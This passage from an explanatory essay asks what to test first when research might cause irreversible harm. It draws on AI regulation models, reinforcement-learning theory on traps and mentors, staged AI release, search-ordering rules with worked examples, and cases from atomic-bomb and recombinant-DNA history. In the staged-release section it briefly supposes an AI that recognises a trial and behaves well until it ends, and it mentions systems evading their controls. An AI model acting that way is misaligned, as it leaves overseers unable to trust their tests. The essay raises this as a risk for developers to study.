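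The proof relies on that bias. If the firm has no private knowledge, the regulator cannot improve on its own best path. If the firm knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, its information must be bad enough to deter even a firm that is too keen on the technology, so society is also better off with the lower level. The paper's second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, shows that the speed limit is the only policy with this best guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

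The right limit depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger, which the theorems do not provide, and the guarantee is only as good as those beliefs. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, notes that expert estimates of the worst risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The regulator would also have to measure the level of the technology and enforce the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave both problems open.

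### Exploration and traps

Computer scientists face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program, usually called an agent, gradually learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Under that assumption, no mistake is permanent, so the agent can safely try everything.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. They prove that if the true environment contains no "heaven" (a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward for ever), then any given event will, with probability 1, either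 happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself even if it tried.

An agent that cannot rule out any environment in advance can never be sure that an untested course of action isn't the best one, so it has to keep trying everything. If some course of action would destroy it with at least a fixed probability, it will eventually be destroyed, because even a small risk adds up over repeated attempts. This is not a failure under the definition of optimality, because an agent in a trap from which nothing can be gained is doing as well as any agent could from there.

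The theorem does not establish when the disaster happens, and it applies only to agents held to this very demanding standard. People do not have to try everything, and they know a good deal about the world before they start. The theorem does show that an agent without such knowledge cannot be guaranteed both to find the best course of action and to stay safe.

Caution has drawbacks too. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulated choice between two options, one of which offers high rewards but may be a trap. Ordinary agents that started with a badly mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe chose the trap repeatedly. A more cautious agent, which does not assume a single probability of danger, did substantially worse than the ordinary agents when the world was fairly safe.

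One option is to ask someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole sequence is the product of these chances. The agent's "regret" is the mentor's chance of surviving the sequence minus its own. The paper requires total regret to approach zero as the sequence gets longer. The usual goal in online learning is weaker, requiring only that the average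 regret per step approach zero, and an agent could meet it while still making 100 potentially fatal mistakes in 10,000 steps.

They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. Their first result is that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

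The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and that the agent knows the set of possible mentor policies. Formally, this set must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated on particular cases. Both are standard measures of how hard a set of rules is to learn. Under these assumptions, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the sequence grows longer.

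*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions permanently change what the agent can do later and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. In these environments, the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Without a mentor, an agent may do best not to act in situations it doesn't understand. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes a cautious algorithm that works this way. Its average regret falls towards zero if the situations always come from the same distribution, a condition that is hard to meet for a technology that keeps changing.

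A doctor can supervise a medical AI system, and a driver can take over from a self-driving car. These mentors already know how to do the job safely. When people build a type of AI system that nobody has handled before, they have no such mentor to help them decide whether to go ahead.

### Releasing AI systems step by step

Supporters of gradual release argue that developers should release AI systems while the systems are still fairly weak, and use what goes wrong to make the next ones safer. The argument is strongest for harms that depend on how people respond. Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but not what happens once everyone has adapted to it. Release may be the only way to learn about those later effects. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave over several years. AI that writes essays might make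 students less motivated at first but later give them better personal teaching.

The record so far offers some support for this idea. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the letter premature. In their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. But "scaling" in their model covers both building larger systems and releasing them more widely, so the record doesn't show how much of the learning required release. The lack of serious harm from earlier steps is also only weak evidence that a later step to a system with new abilities would be safe.

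Whether gradual release is the cautious option depends on the alternative. It is almost always better than releasing a powerful system to everyone at once, just as the firm's second pilot was better than an untested release, but it may be worse than keeping the system in the laboratory. Supporters and critics of gradual release can both be right, because supporters often make the first comparison and critics the second.

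The argument also works only if developers leave enough time between steps. If a harm takes two years to appear, a developer that releases a stronger system every few months will have taken several more steps before it learns of the harm from the first. Developers also need to be able to undo a release, which may be difficult even for everyday uses. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

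Above all, the warning has to come before the catastrophe. Suppose the firm releases its technology in stages. If the technology is dangerous, there is a probability *w* that the first sign is a repairable accident that costs 20 and leads the firm to stop. Otherwise the first sign is the full loss of 1,000. Staged release is then worth

19 − 0.05 × [20*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)] = −31 + 49*w*,

so it is better than never releasing the technology only if *w* is above about 63 per cent. For misinformation or faulty software, *w* may be close to 1, because small failures are common and people notice them. For a permanent loss of human control over AI, nobody has a reliable estimate of *w*. It could be low, since a system too weak to take control may show no sign of what a stronger one would do, and a system that recognised a trial might behave well until the trial was over.

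Laboratory tests do not remove this problem entirely. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general AI agent will meet situations in real use that its developers never created in the laboratory. But a failed test in a well-isolated laboratory usually does less harm than a failed release. Developers therefore have good reason to learn whatever they can in the laboratory about dangers that might be permanent, such as whether a system can evade its controls. They also have good reason to rely on release mainly for finding problems that only public use can reveal and that they can still fix afterwards.

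## In what order should uncertain research projects be tried?

A team that cannot do all its laboratory work at once has to choose an order, even if all the work is safe. An ordering rule is a procedure for deciding which of several uncertain projects to do first. The most convenient rules give each project an index, a number that depends on that project alone, so the team only has to rank the numbers. Without an index, a team with ten projects might have to compare more than 3.6 million possible orders.

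### Checks that can each stop a project

Suppose a project can go ahead only if it passes several checks, as a new product must pass all its safety tests before launch. If it fails one, the team drops it and saves the cost of the checks it has not yet run. The average bill is lowest when the team runs the checks in increasing order of

cost ÷ chance of stopping the project.

*Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits this rule to Mitten and Boothroyd, who published it separately in 1960, and to Kadane, who found it independently in 1969.

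The proof works by swapping two neighbouring checks. Let their costs be *a* and *b*, and let their chances of stopping the project be *p* and *q*. Once the team reaches this pair, the two orders cost on average

*a* before *b*: *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*

*b* before *a*: *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*.

The top line is smaller when *qa* < *pb*, which is the same as *a*/*p* < *b*/*q*. The swap doesn't change the average cost of the other checks. The team has already done the earlier ones, and it reaches the later ones only if the project passes both swapped checks, which is equally likely in either order. So whenever a check comes directly before one with a lower ratio, swapping them reduces the average cost. When no such swap is left, the checks are in increasing order of the ratio.

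For example, suppose check A costs 1 and stops the project 10 per cent of the time, so its ratio of cost to stopping probability is 10. Check B costs 4 and stops the project 50 per cent of the time, so its ratio is 8. Running B first costs 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average, and running A first costs 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so B should go first even though it costs four times as much as A.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the task that yields the most information per unit of time, and suggests the rate of failure as one measure of this. Many researchers would instead start with A because it is quick and will probably go well, but he argues that starting with the easiest or quickest task is often counterproductive.

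The rate matters because a team may discover a failure before it finishes the task. Suppose one task takes a week and fails 10 per cent of the time, and another takes six weeks and fails half the time. If failures appear only at the end, the ratios of expected time to failure probability are 10 and 12, so the short task should go first. If failures appear at a constant rate during the work, the team will spend an average of 4.3 weeks on the long task. The ratios are then 9.5 and 8.7, so the long task should go first.

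The rule also has a version for cases where one success is enough, such as a patient who needs only one treatment that works. The best order is then to start with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success and work up, according to *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this research by Ünlüyurt (2025). The proof is the same, with success in place of failure.

Checks that sometimes give wrong answers don't change the order if their errors are independent, because what the team spends depends only on how often each check stops the project, rightly or wrongly. Errors do affect how many checks the team should run. Ünlüyurt describes models in which a team repeats unreliable tests or keeps testing until it reaches a set level of confidence.

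### When the check itself is dangerous

So far the only cost of a check has been the money or time it takes. Now suppose running B has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. That adds 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 to its average cost.

| Check | Average cost | Chance of stopping the project | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| B, if safe | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| B, with a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 | 6 | 50% | 12 |

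The order now reverses, and A should go first, because one time in ten it makes the dangerous check unnecessary. The expected cost is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 if the team runs A first and 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 if it runs B first. If the team had seven checks like A, it should run all seven before B, and it would then have to run B less than half the time.

The danger also affects whether the team should run B at all. Once the project has passed A, B is worth running only if a successful project would bring in more than 12, compared with 8 if B were safe.

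The two orders cost the same when the chance of the loss is 0.1 per cent, and for a new kind of danger few people could say whether the true chance was higher or lower. But if the possible loss is very large, the order depends less on the estimate. With a loss of 1,000,000, A should go first even if the chance is only 0.001 per cent, because B's ratio is then 28. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, B's ratio is about 4,000, and a safe check with a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project should go first even if it costs 400. When a check might cause an unrecoverable loss, the team should therefore run nearly every safe check that has a real chance of stopping the project before running it.

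### Choosing the best of several alternatives

Often a team wants the best of several solutions and will use only one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, models this problem as a search through closed boxes. Opening a box costs *c* and reveals a reward *x*, drawn from a probability distribution the searcher already knows. The searcher can stop at any time and take the best reward found so far.

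Weitzman gives each box an index, which he calls its reservation price and which others call its reservation value. It is the number *z* that satisfies

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

A box's reservation value is the reward *z* at which a searcher who already had *z* would find that the average improvement from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. The best plan is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value each time, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed.

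Suppose project X costs 5 and pays 100 with a probability of 0.2, and project Y costs 5 and pays 60 with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise they pay nothing. For X, 5 = 0.2 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 75. For Y, 5 = 0.9 × (60 − *z*), so *z* is about 54. The rule puts X first, although X will probably fail and Y will probably succeed. The averages are

X first: −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−5 + 0.9 × 60) = 54.2

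Trying Y first gives an expected value of −5 + 0.9 × (−5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60) + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.2 × 100) = 53.2.

Both orders end with the same best result, but starting with X saves 5 one time in five, because the team can skip Y if X succeeds. A team that starts with Y will go on to X whatever happens, since X is worth trying even with 60 in hand.

In Weitzman's own example, a research department can develop either or both of two processes, alpha and omega. Alpha will save 100 or 55 with equal chance, while omega has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, has the higher average saving and is less risky. With interest at 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, which is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

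Suppose every project would produce the same reward *R* if it succeeded. A project that costs *c* and succeeds with chance *p* then has a reservation value of *R* − *c*/*p*, so ranking projects from highest to lowest reservation value is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest cost divided by chance of success.

The reservation value doesn't depend on how bad the results below *z* are, because the searcher will not use them. Weitzman concludes that projects with a small chance of a large reward "should be prime candidates for early investigation". That advice assumes that the searcher loses no more than the fee when a project fails, which isn't true of research that could do permanent damage.

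Suppose X also has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Its average cost rises from 5 to 10 and its reservation value falls to 50, below Y's. Starting with Y is now worth 50, while starting with X is worth 49.2. If Y succeeds, trying X is no longer worthwhile, so the team will run X only when Y fails, which happens one time in ten. Starting with Y therefore reduces the chance of the loss from 0.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

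### Projects that reveal themselves gradually

In Weitzman's model, a project reveals nothing until it is complete. Most research gives some indication of how it will turn out along the way, and a team can abandon it halfway. The mathematician John Gittins found an index for projects of this kind in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

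Suppose a team has only one project and a standing offer of a fixed sum, which it can take at any point by giving up the project. The team should carry on if the sum is small and take it at once if the sum is large. The project's Gittins index is the sum at which both choices are equally good. With several projects, the best plan is always to work on the one with the highest index, and to recalculate that index whenever the work reveals something new. Weitzman's reservation value is the Gittins index of an unopened box.

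Suppose a third project, W, costs 5 and pays 90 half the time, so its index is 80. If X is safe and the team has to carry it out in one piece, its index is 75 and W should go first. Now suppose the team can split X into a trial that costs 1 and a main stage that costs 4. Half the time the trial shows that X is hopeless, and otherwise the chance of success rises to 40 per cent. The total cost and the overall chance of success are unchanged, but the index *G* now satisfies

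1 = 0.5 × [0.4 × (100 − *G*) − 4],

which gives *G* = 85. The team should start with the trial of X. If the trial goes well, the index rises to 90 and the team should finish X. If it goes badly, the index falls below zero and the team should switch to W. A project therefore moves up the order when a cheap first stage can show that it will fail.

The index also solves the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rates of success, such as coins of unknown bias. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which a colleague asked a well-known researcher what he would say if he heard that someone had solved this problem. The researcher replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

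Simpler rules, such as looking only one step ahead, can give the wrong order. Scully and Terenin consider a searcher who has a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 half the time, and the second contains 18 a fifth of the time. Opening the first box brings the larger expected immediate gain, 1 compared with 0.6. But the second has the higher Gittins index, 13 compared with 12, and opening it first gives a higher expected net reward, 11.4 compared with 11.3. The loss is small here, but they cite a case in which looking only one step ahead does arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

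The proof that the index is optimal assumes that the team works on one project at a time, that a project doesn't change while the team works on another, and that the results of one project give no information about the others. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", although the index often does well in practice when these assumptions don't hold. Weitzman hoped that his rule would be a useful rough guide to more realistic problems.

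### Shared results and fixed sequences

Work whose result bears on several projects should usually come earlier. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule for how much.

Suppose five projects like X each cost 5 and have a 0.2 probability of paying 100, and all five depend on one assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the assumption is false, every project will fail, and if it is true, each has a 40 per cent chance of success. A team that tries the projects one after another should give up after four failures, and this plan is worth about 28. Starting with a study that costs 1 and settles whether the assumption is true raises the value to about 39, so the team should do the study first. Weitzman's rule would put the study last, because it produces nothing the team can use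 directly and so has a reservation value of −1.

Overlap between checks has a similar effect. If the dangerous version of B would also catch every fault that A catches, A is unnecessary once the project has passed B. Running B first then costs 6, compared with 6.4 for running A first, so the more dangerous check now goes before the safe one. With a larger possible loss, A would go first again.

Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when results depend on one another, even in the simple case where one failed check stops the project, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019) examines a searcher who wants to maximize the best reward found minus the time spent searching. It shows that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of what even the best plan made in advance would achieve.

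Some steps also have to follow others. A preparatory step that could never stop the project would go last under the ratio rule, but it should come earlier if it makes a powerful check possible. Suppose B is safe again but needs a data set that costs 0.5 to prepare. Together, the data set and B cost 4.5 and have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, a ratio of 9, so both should still go before A. If the data set cost 2, the ratio would be 12 and A should go first. Ünlüyurt notes that an efficient exact method exists when each check has at most one immediate prerequisite, but that the general problem is NP-complete.

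### Parallel teams

Running checks in parallel means paying for some that an earlier failure would have made unnecessary. Agnetis and colleagues prove that if the only aim is to minimize average cost, only a deadline justifies running checks in parallel. Groups of parallel checks should go in increasing order of the group's total cost divided by the chance that at least one check in the group stops the project.

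That rule orders the groups but doesn't determine which checks to group together. Agnetis and colleagues give an example in which a team must complete three checks in two days, running at most two a day. With one choice of figures, the decisive check costs 1 and stops the project 99 per cent of the time. A second check is free and a third costs 100, and each of these stops the project 1 per cent of the time. The free check has the lowest ratio, but a team that starts with it alone must run the other two together the next day, at an average cost of about 100. Starting with the decisive check and leaving the expensive one for the second day costs about 2. With parallel teams, cheap and decisive work should go first and expensive work later.

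Parallel work has a clearer advantage when one success is enough and nobody knows how long each attempt will take. Watt shows in *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes* that running attempts side by side can then be faster on average than any serial order, even on a single computer processor. Suppose two methods each take one hour nine times out of ten and 100 hours otherwise. Running one method to the end takes 10.9 hours on average. If both share the processor equally, the first to finish takes about 4 hours on average, because both are slow only one time in a hundred.

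Dangerous projects are an exception. If two teams start X and Y together, X runs even when Y would have made it unnecessary, and the chance of the loss rises from 0.05 per cent back to 0.5 per cent. A team should therefore wait for the results of any safe work that might make a dangerous project unnecessary before starting that project.

### Known deadlines

If X is safe again and there is enough time for both projects, choosing the wrong order reduces the total value by less than 2 per cent. A deadline can make the choice much more important. If the team has time for only one project, Y is worth 49 and X only 15. X loses its advantage, which was that the team could still try Y if X failed.

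Weitzman noted that his rule cannot be used to choose which projects to try when there is time for only some of them, although it gives the right order once they are chosen. He expected such a time limit to favour less risky projects. But the right choice also depends on what the team already has. With time for one more project, a team with nothing should try Y, while a team that already has a result worth 60 should try X, because Y could not improve on that result.

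Projects may also have separate deadlines. Suppose the team can try both projects, but the only person able to do Y will leave if the team doesn't start with it. Starting with X then means giving up Y and is worth 15, while starting with Y and continuing to X is worth 53.2. Compared with having no deadline, starting with Y loses only 1, while ignoring the deadline and starting with X loses 39.2.

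Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* that Weitzman's order can do arbitrarily badly when boxes have separate deadlines. In their example, two boxes cost almost the same to open and have the same small chance of containing a large prize. One of them contains a prize of 1 if it does not contain the large prize, but the searcher can open it only in the first round. The other has a slightly higher reservation value, so Weitzman's rule opens it first, and the box with the deadline expires unopened. If the large prize is 100 and the chance of winning it is 1 per cent, Weitzman's rule earns about 0.01 on average, while opening the expiring box first earns at least 1.

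Qin and colleagues also give a simple strategy that guarantees an average reward at least half that of the best possible plan. The searcher sets a threshold, chooses a set of boxes that can all be opened in time, opens them in an order fixed in advance, and accepts the first reward above the threshold. Qin and colleagues prove that no strategy with a fixed order can guarantee more than about 78 per cent of what the best flexible plan would earn. In Weitzman's original problem, the best fixed order earns as much as any flexible plan, but when time is short, a team should be ready to change its order after each result.

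The value of a result may also change with time. *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) models projects that take different lengths of time and whose results lose value once the searcher has them. A project with a long lead time is worth starting only if it can start early, and a project whose results soon go out of date should finish close to the decision. Both considerations affect AI evaluations meant to inform a release decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the best order also depends on how likely each date is.

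### Losses that end all later work

The earlier calculations treated the loss of 1,000 as a large bill, after which the team carried on. Some losses would end the research altogether. Weitzman covers this case in a footnote to a more general version of his equation,

*c* = β E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] − (1 − β)*z*.

He introduces β to discount rewards that arrive later, but notes that 1 − β can also stand for the chance of a "catastrophic accident" that cancels all rewards and ends the search. A 2 per cent chance of such an accident lowers X's reservation value from 75 to about 68. Y should go first only if the chance is above about 6.5 per cent. That threshold is high because, in this model, an accident makes the team lose only the rewards it might have collected. If the accident also harms others, the average harm must be included in *c*, as it was for the loss of 1,000, and a much smaller chance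 is enough to reverse the order.

Weitzman also applies his equation to an older puzzle about a gold-mining machine. Mine *i* contains *G*ᵢ of gold, and after digging it out the machine has a chance *q*ᵢ of breaking down for good. The owner should always dig next in the mine with the highest *G*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. Suppose one mine holds 10 with a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown, and another holds 50 with a 10 per cent chance. The ratios are 1,000 and 500, so the smaller mine should come first. That order yields 10 + 0.99 × 50 = 59.5 on average, while the reverse yields 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 59. Dangerous work moves later in the order because it puts all the work after it at risk.

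Splitting the work between machines can limit the damage from a failed job. Agnetis and colleagues describe a related problem in which a failure blocks only the later jobs on the same machine. Separate laboratories similarly protect against an accident that closes one of them, but not against an accident that ends all research.

The gold-mining rule also assumes that the owner keeps the gold already dug. If a breakdown destroyed that too, the average would be 0.99 × 0.9 × 60 = 53.5 in either order. Human extinction is more like this second case, because earlier discoveries could benefit people only until then. Completing safe but unrelated projects first would therefore do little to reduce the expected loss. Safe work should go first when its results could lead people to cancel the dangerous project or make it less dangerous.

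## What did other sciences do first when an experiment might be irreversible?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb, the biologists who first spliced genes and the chemists who might one day build mirror-image bacteria all had to decide what to find out before going ahead. They chose different orders of research, largely because only the physicists could answer most of their question by calculation.

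### Igniting the atmosphere

*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes a meeting at Berkeley in July 1942 where Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and a few other theorists discussed nuclear fusion. Enrico Fermi had suggested the year before that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make heavy hydrogen fuse. Teller worried that the bomb might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world.

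Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, took it seriously. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, he thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's papers had "put the question really at rest" (quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314).

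It is less clear what the physicists had shown before they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The detailed argument people now cite comes from LA-602, a report Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, 13 months after the test. Some popular accounts wrongly date it to six months before the test. The earlier reasoning was probably similar, but Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that it had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe by comparison, so he had a motive to overstate the earlier uncertainty.

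LA-602 treats the question as a balance between two rates. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, and some of it passes to the electrons in the hot air. The electrons radiate it away, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The report therefore calculates a safety factor,

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second,

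and a value above 1 at every temperature means that the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (the most they thought possible), and that all the energy stayed where it was produced. The losses still exceeded the gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat enough air, a sphere 57 metres in radius, to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. In a sphere that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off extra energy, a loss that the factor of 1.6 does not include.

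The calculation was a good first step. It needed a few theorists and no dangerous experiment, and it delayed nothing because others could build the bomb at the same time. A bad result could also have stopped the test, at least in principle, because one government controlled the only project that was close to a bomb. It is harder to say whether a bad result would have stopped the test in wartime.

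The conclusion of LA-602 is more tentative than its reputation suggests. LA-602 allows for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist Percy Bridgman had raised a similar worry in March 1946 about an underwater bomb test planned for that summer. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. The test took place in July, a few weeks before the date on LA-602.

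### What the Castle Bravo test showed about calculations

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. By either estimate, the bomb was two to three times as powerful as its designers expected.

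The error came from a reaction they had left out. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, the isotope they expected to react. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but neutrons in the explosion turned it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily.

An error of that size would be larger than LA-602's lowest safety factor. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bomb's designers were making a best estimate, while LA-602 deliberately overstated the danger. LA-602 also checked reactions other than the obvious one, including those between nitrogen and the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the sea. But exaggerating the strength of the reactions considered gives no protection against one that was overlooked, and Bravo's designers had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's own fuel.

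The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 per cent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation would barely change the overall risk, so the next research should be an independent check for serious mistakes.

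### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971, the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and Pollack feared that the modified bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

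The biologists began with evidence that already existed. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a meeting in January 1973 at which about 100 scientists reviewed what they knew about viruses and cancer. They found no proof that any of these viruses caused cancer in people. Some early polio vaccine had been contaminated with the virus SV40, and the available data on several million people who received it showed no change in cancer rates. The review was quick and put nobody at further risk, but it could not show what SV40's genes would do inside a gut bacterium, because no bacterium carrying them existed.

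By 1974, biologists could join DNA from almost any two sources. In July, Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The voluntary moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

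In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume banned experiments on recombinant DNA. Fredrickson writes that the answers would have to come from the banned experiments themselves, so researchers could learn only by going ahead. *Trust in Science*, an article on bans in biology, adds that research on recombinant DNA is hard to separate from its use, because even the research needs live microbes that can multiply and escape.

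The pause had produced little new evidence about the danger. When James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium, the biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. But scientists at Asilomar did find a better way to contain the risk. Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. The conference then agreed to resume most experiments under safeguards and to keep the ban on the most dangerous ones.

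The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned this agreement into detailed rules. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and supply evidence that it could not survive outside the laboratory.

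| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists call for the moratorium |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference ends it for most experiments |
| June 1976 | NIH issues containment rules |
| June 1977 | Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agree that K-12 is harmless |
| December 1978 | NIH relaxes the rules |
| March 1979 | Polyoma virus results appear |
| September 1979 | NIH issues its final plan for assessing the risks |

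In recombinant DNA research, containment came first, then expert opinion, then weaker containment. The results of the main risk experiments were published only after all three. The NIH director also issued the 1976 rules before their environmental impact statement was complete, because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

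### The polyoma experiments

The risk experiments used polyoma, a virus that infects mice. Researchers at NIH put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, by mouth or by injection, to see whether the animals became infected. Time's *Doomsday* reported plans for "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses in a sealed P4 trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds. Mice given live bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

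A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested how dangerous the DNA was without any bacteria. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the virus itself at infecting mice, though the average infective dose was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, roughly 1,000 times as much or more, did not become infected. This mattered because the original fear concerned bacteria in the gut.

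These results suggest that growing polyoma DNA in weakened bacteria was safer than growing the virus itself, which scientists already did. They are weaker evidence about other viruses and hardier bacteria. In December 1979, a member of NIH's advisory committee objected that nobody had run the survival and gene-transfer tests with wild *E. coli*, and that disabled strains had survived in people better than expected. He thought the polyoma results themselves were a reason for more caution.

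Critics also questioned why NIH had chosen this test. According to an opinion piece in Grist, the historian Susan Wright charged that the planners wanted a politically reassuring experiment. The piece quotes one planner as calling the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and another as conceding that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense. It also claims that some test animals developed tumours. The piece is hostile to genetic engineering, so it is weak evidence about the results, but the quoted remarks show a real problem with letting people who want to resume their work choose the test. They have a reason to pick one that is likely to come out well, and little can be learned from such a test.

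A bad result in 1979 could have slowed the work but probably not ended it. NIH could withhold money from universities, but Congress never passed a law that bound private companies, and thousands of laboratories were soon using the technique. NIH could still have tightened its rules, which it was revising about every three months. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them later was sensible, because an escape would have been harder to undo than a delay.

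Putting containment before measurement also made sense, because when the test is itself the dangerous step, making it safer should usually come first. The NIH's decision to relax containment before the main test results were published is harder to justify, although officials may have known the results by then.

### Mirror life

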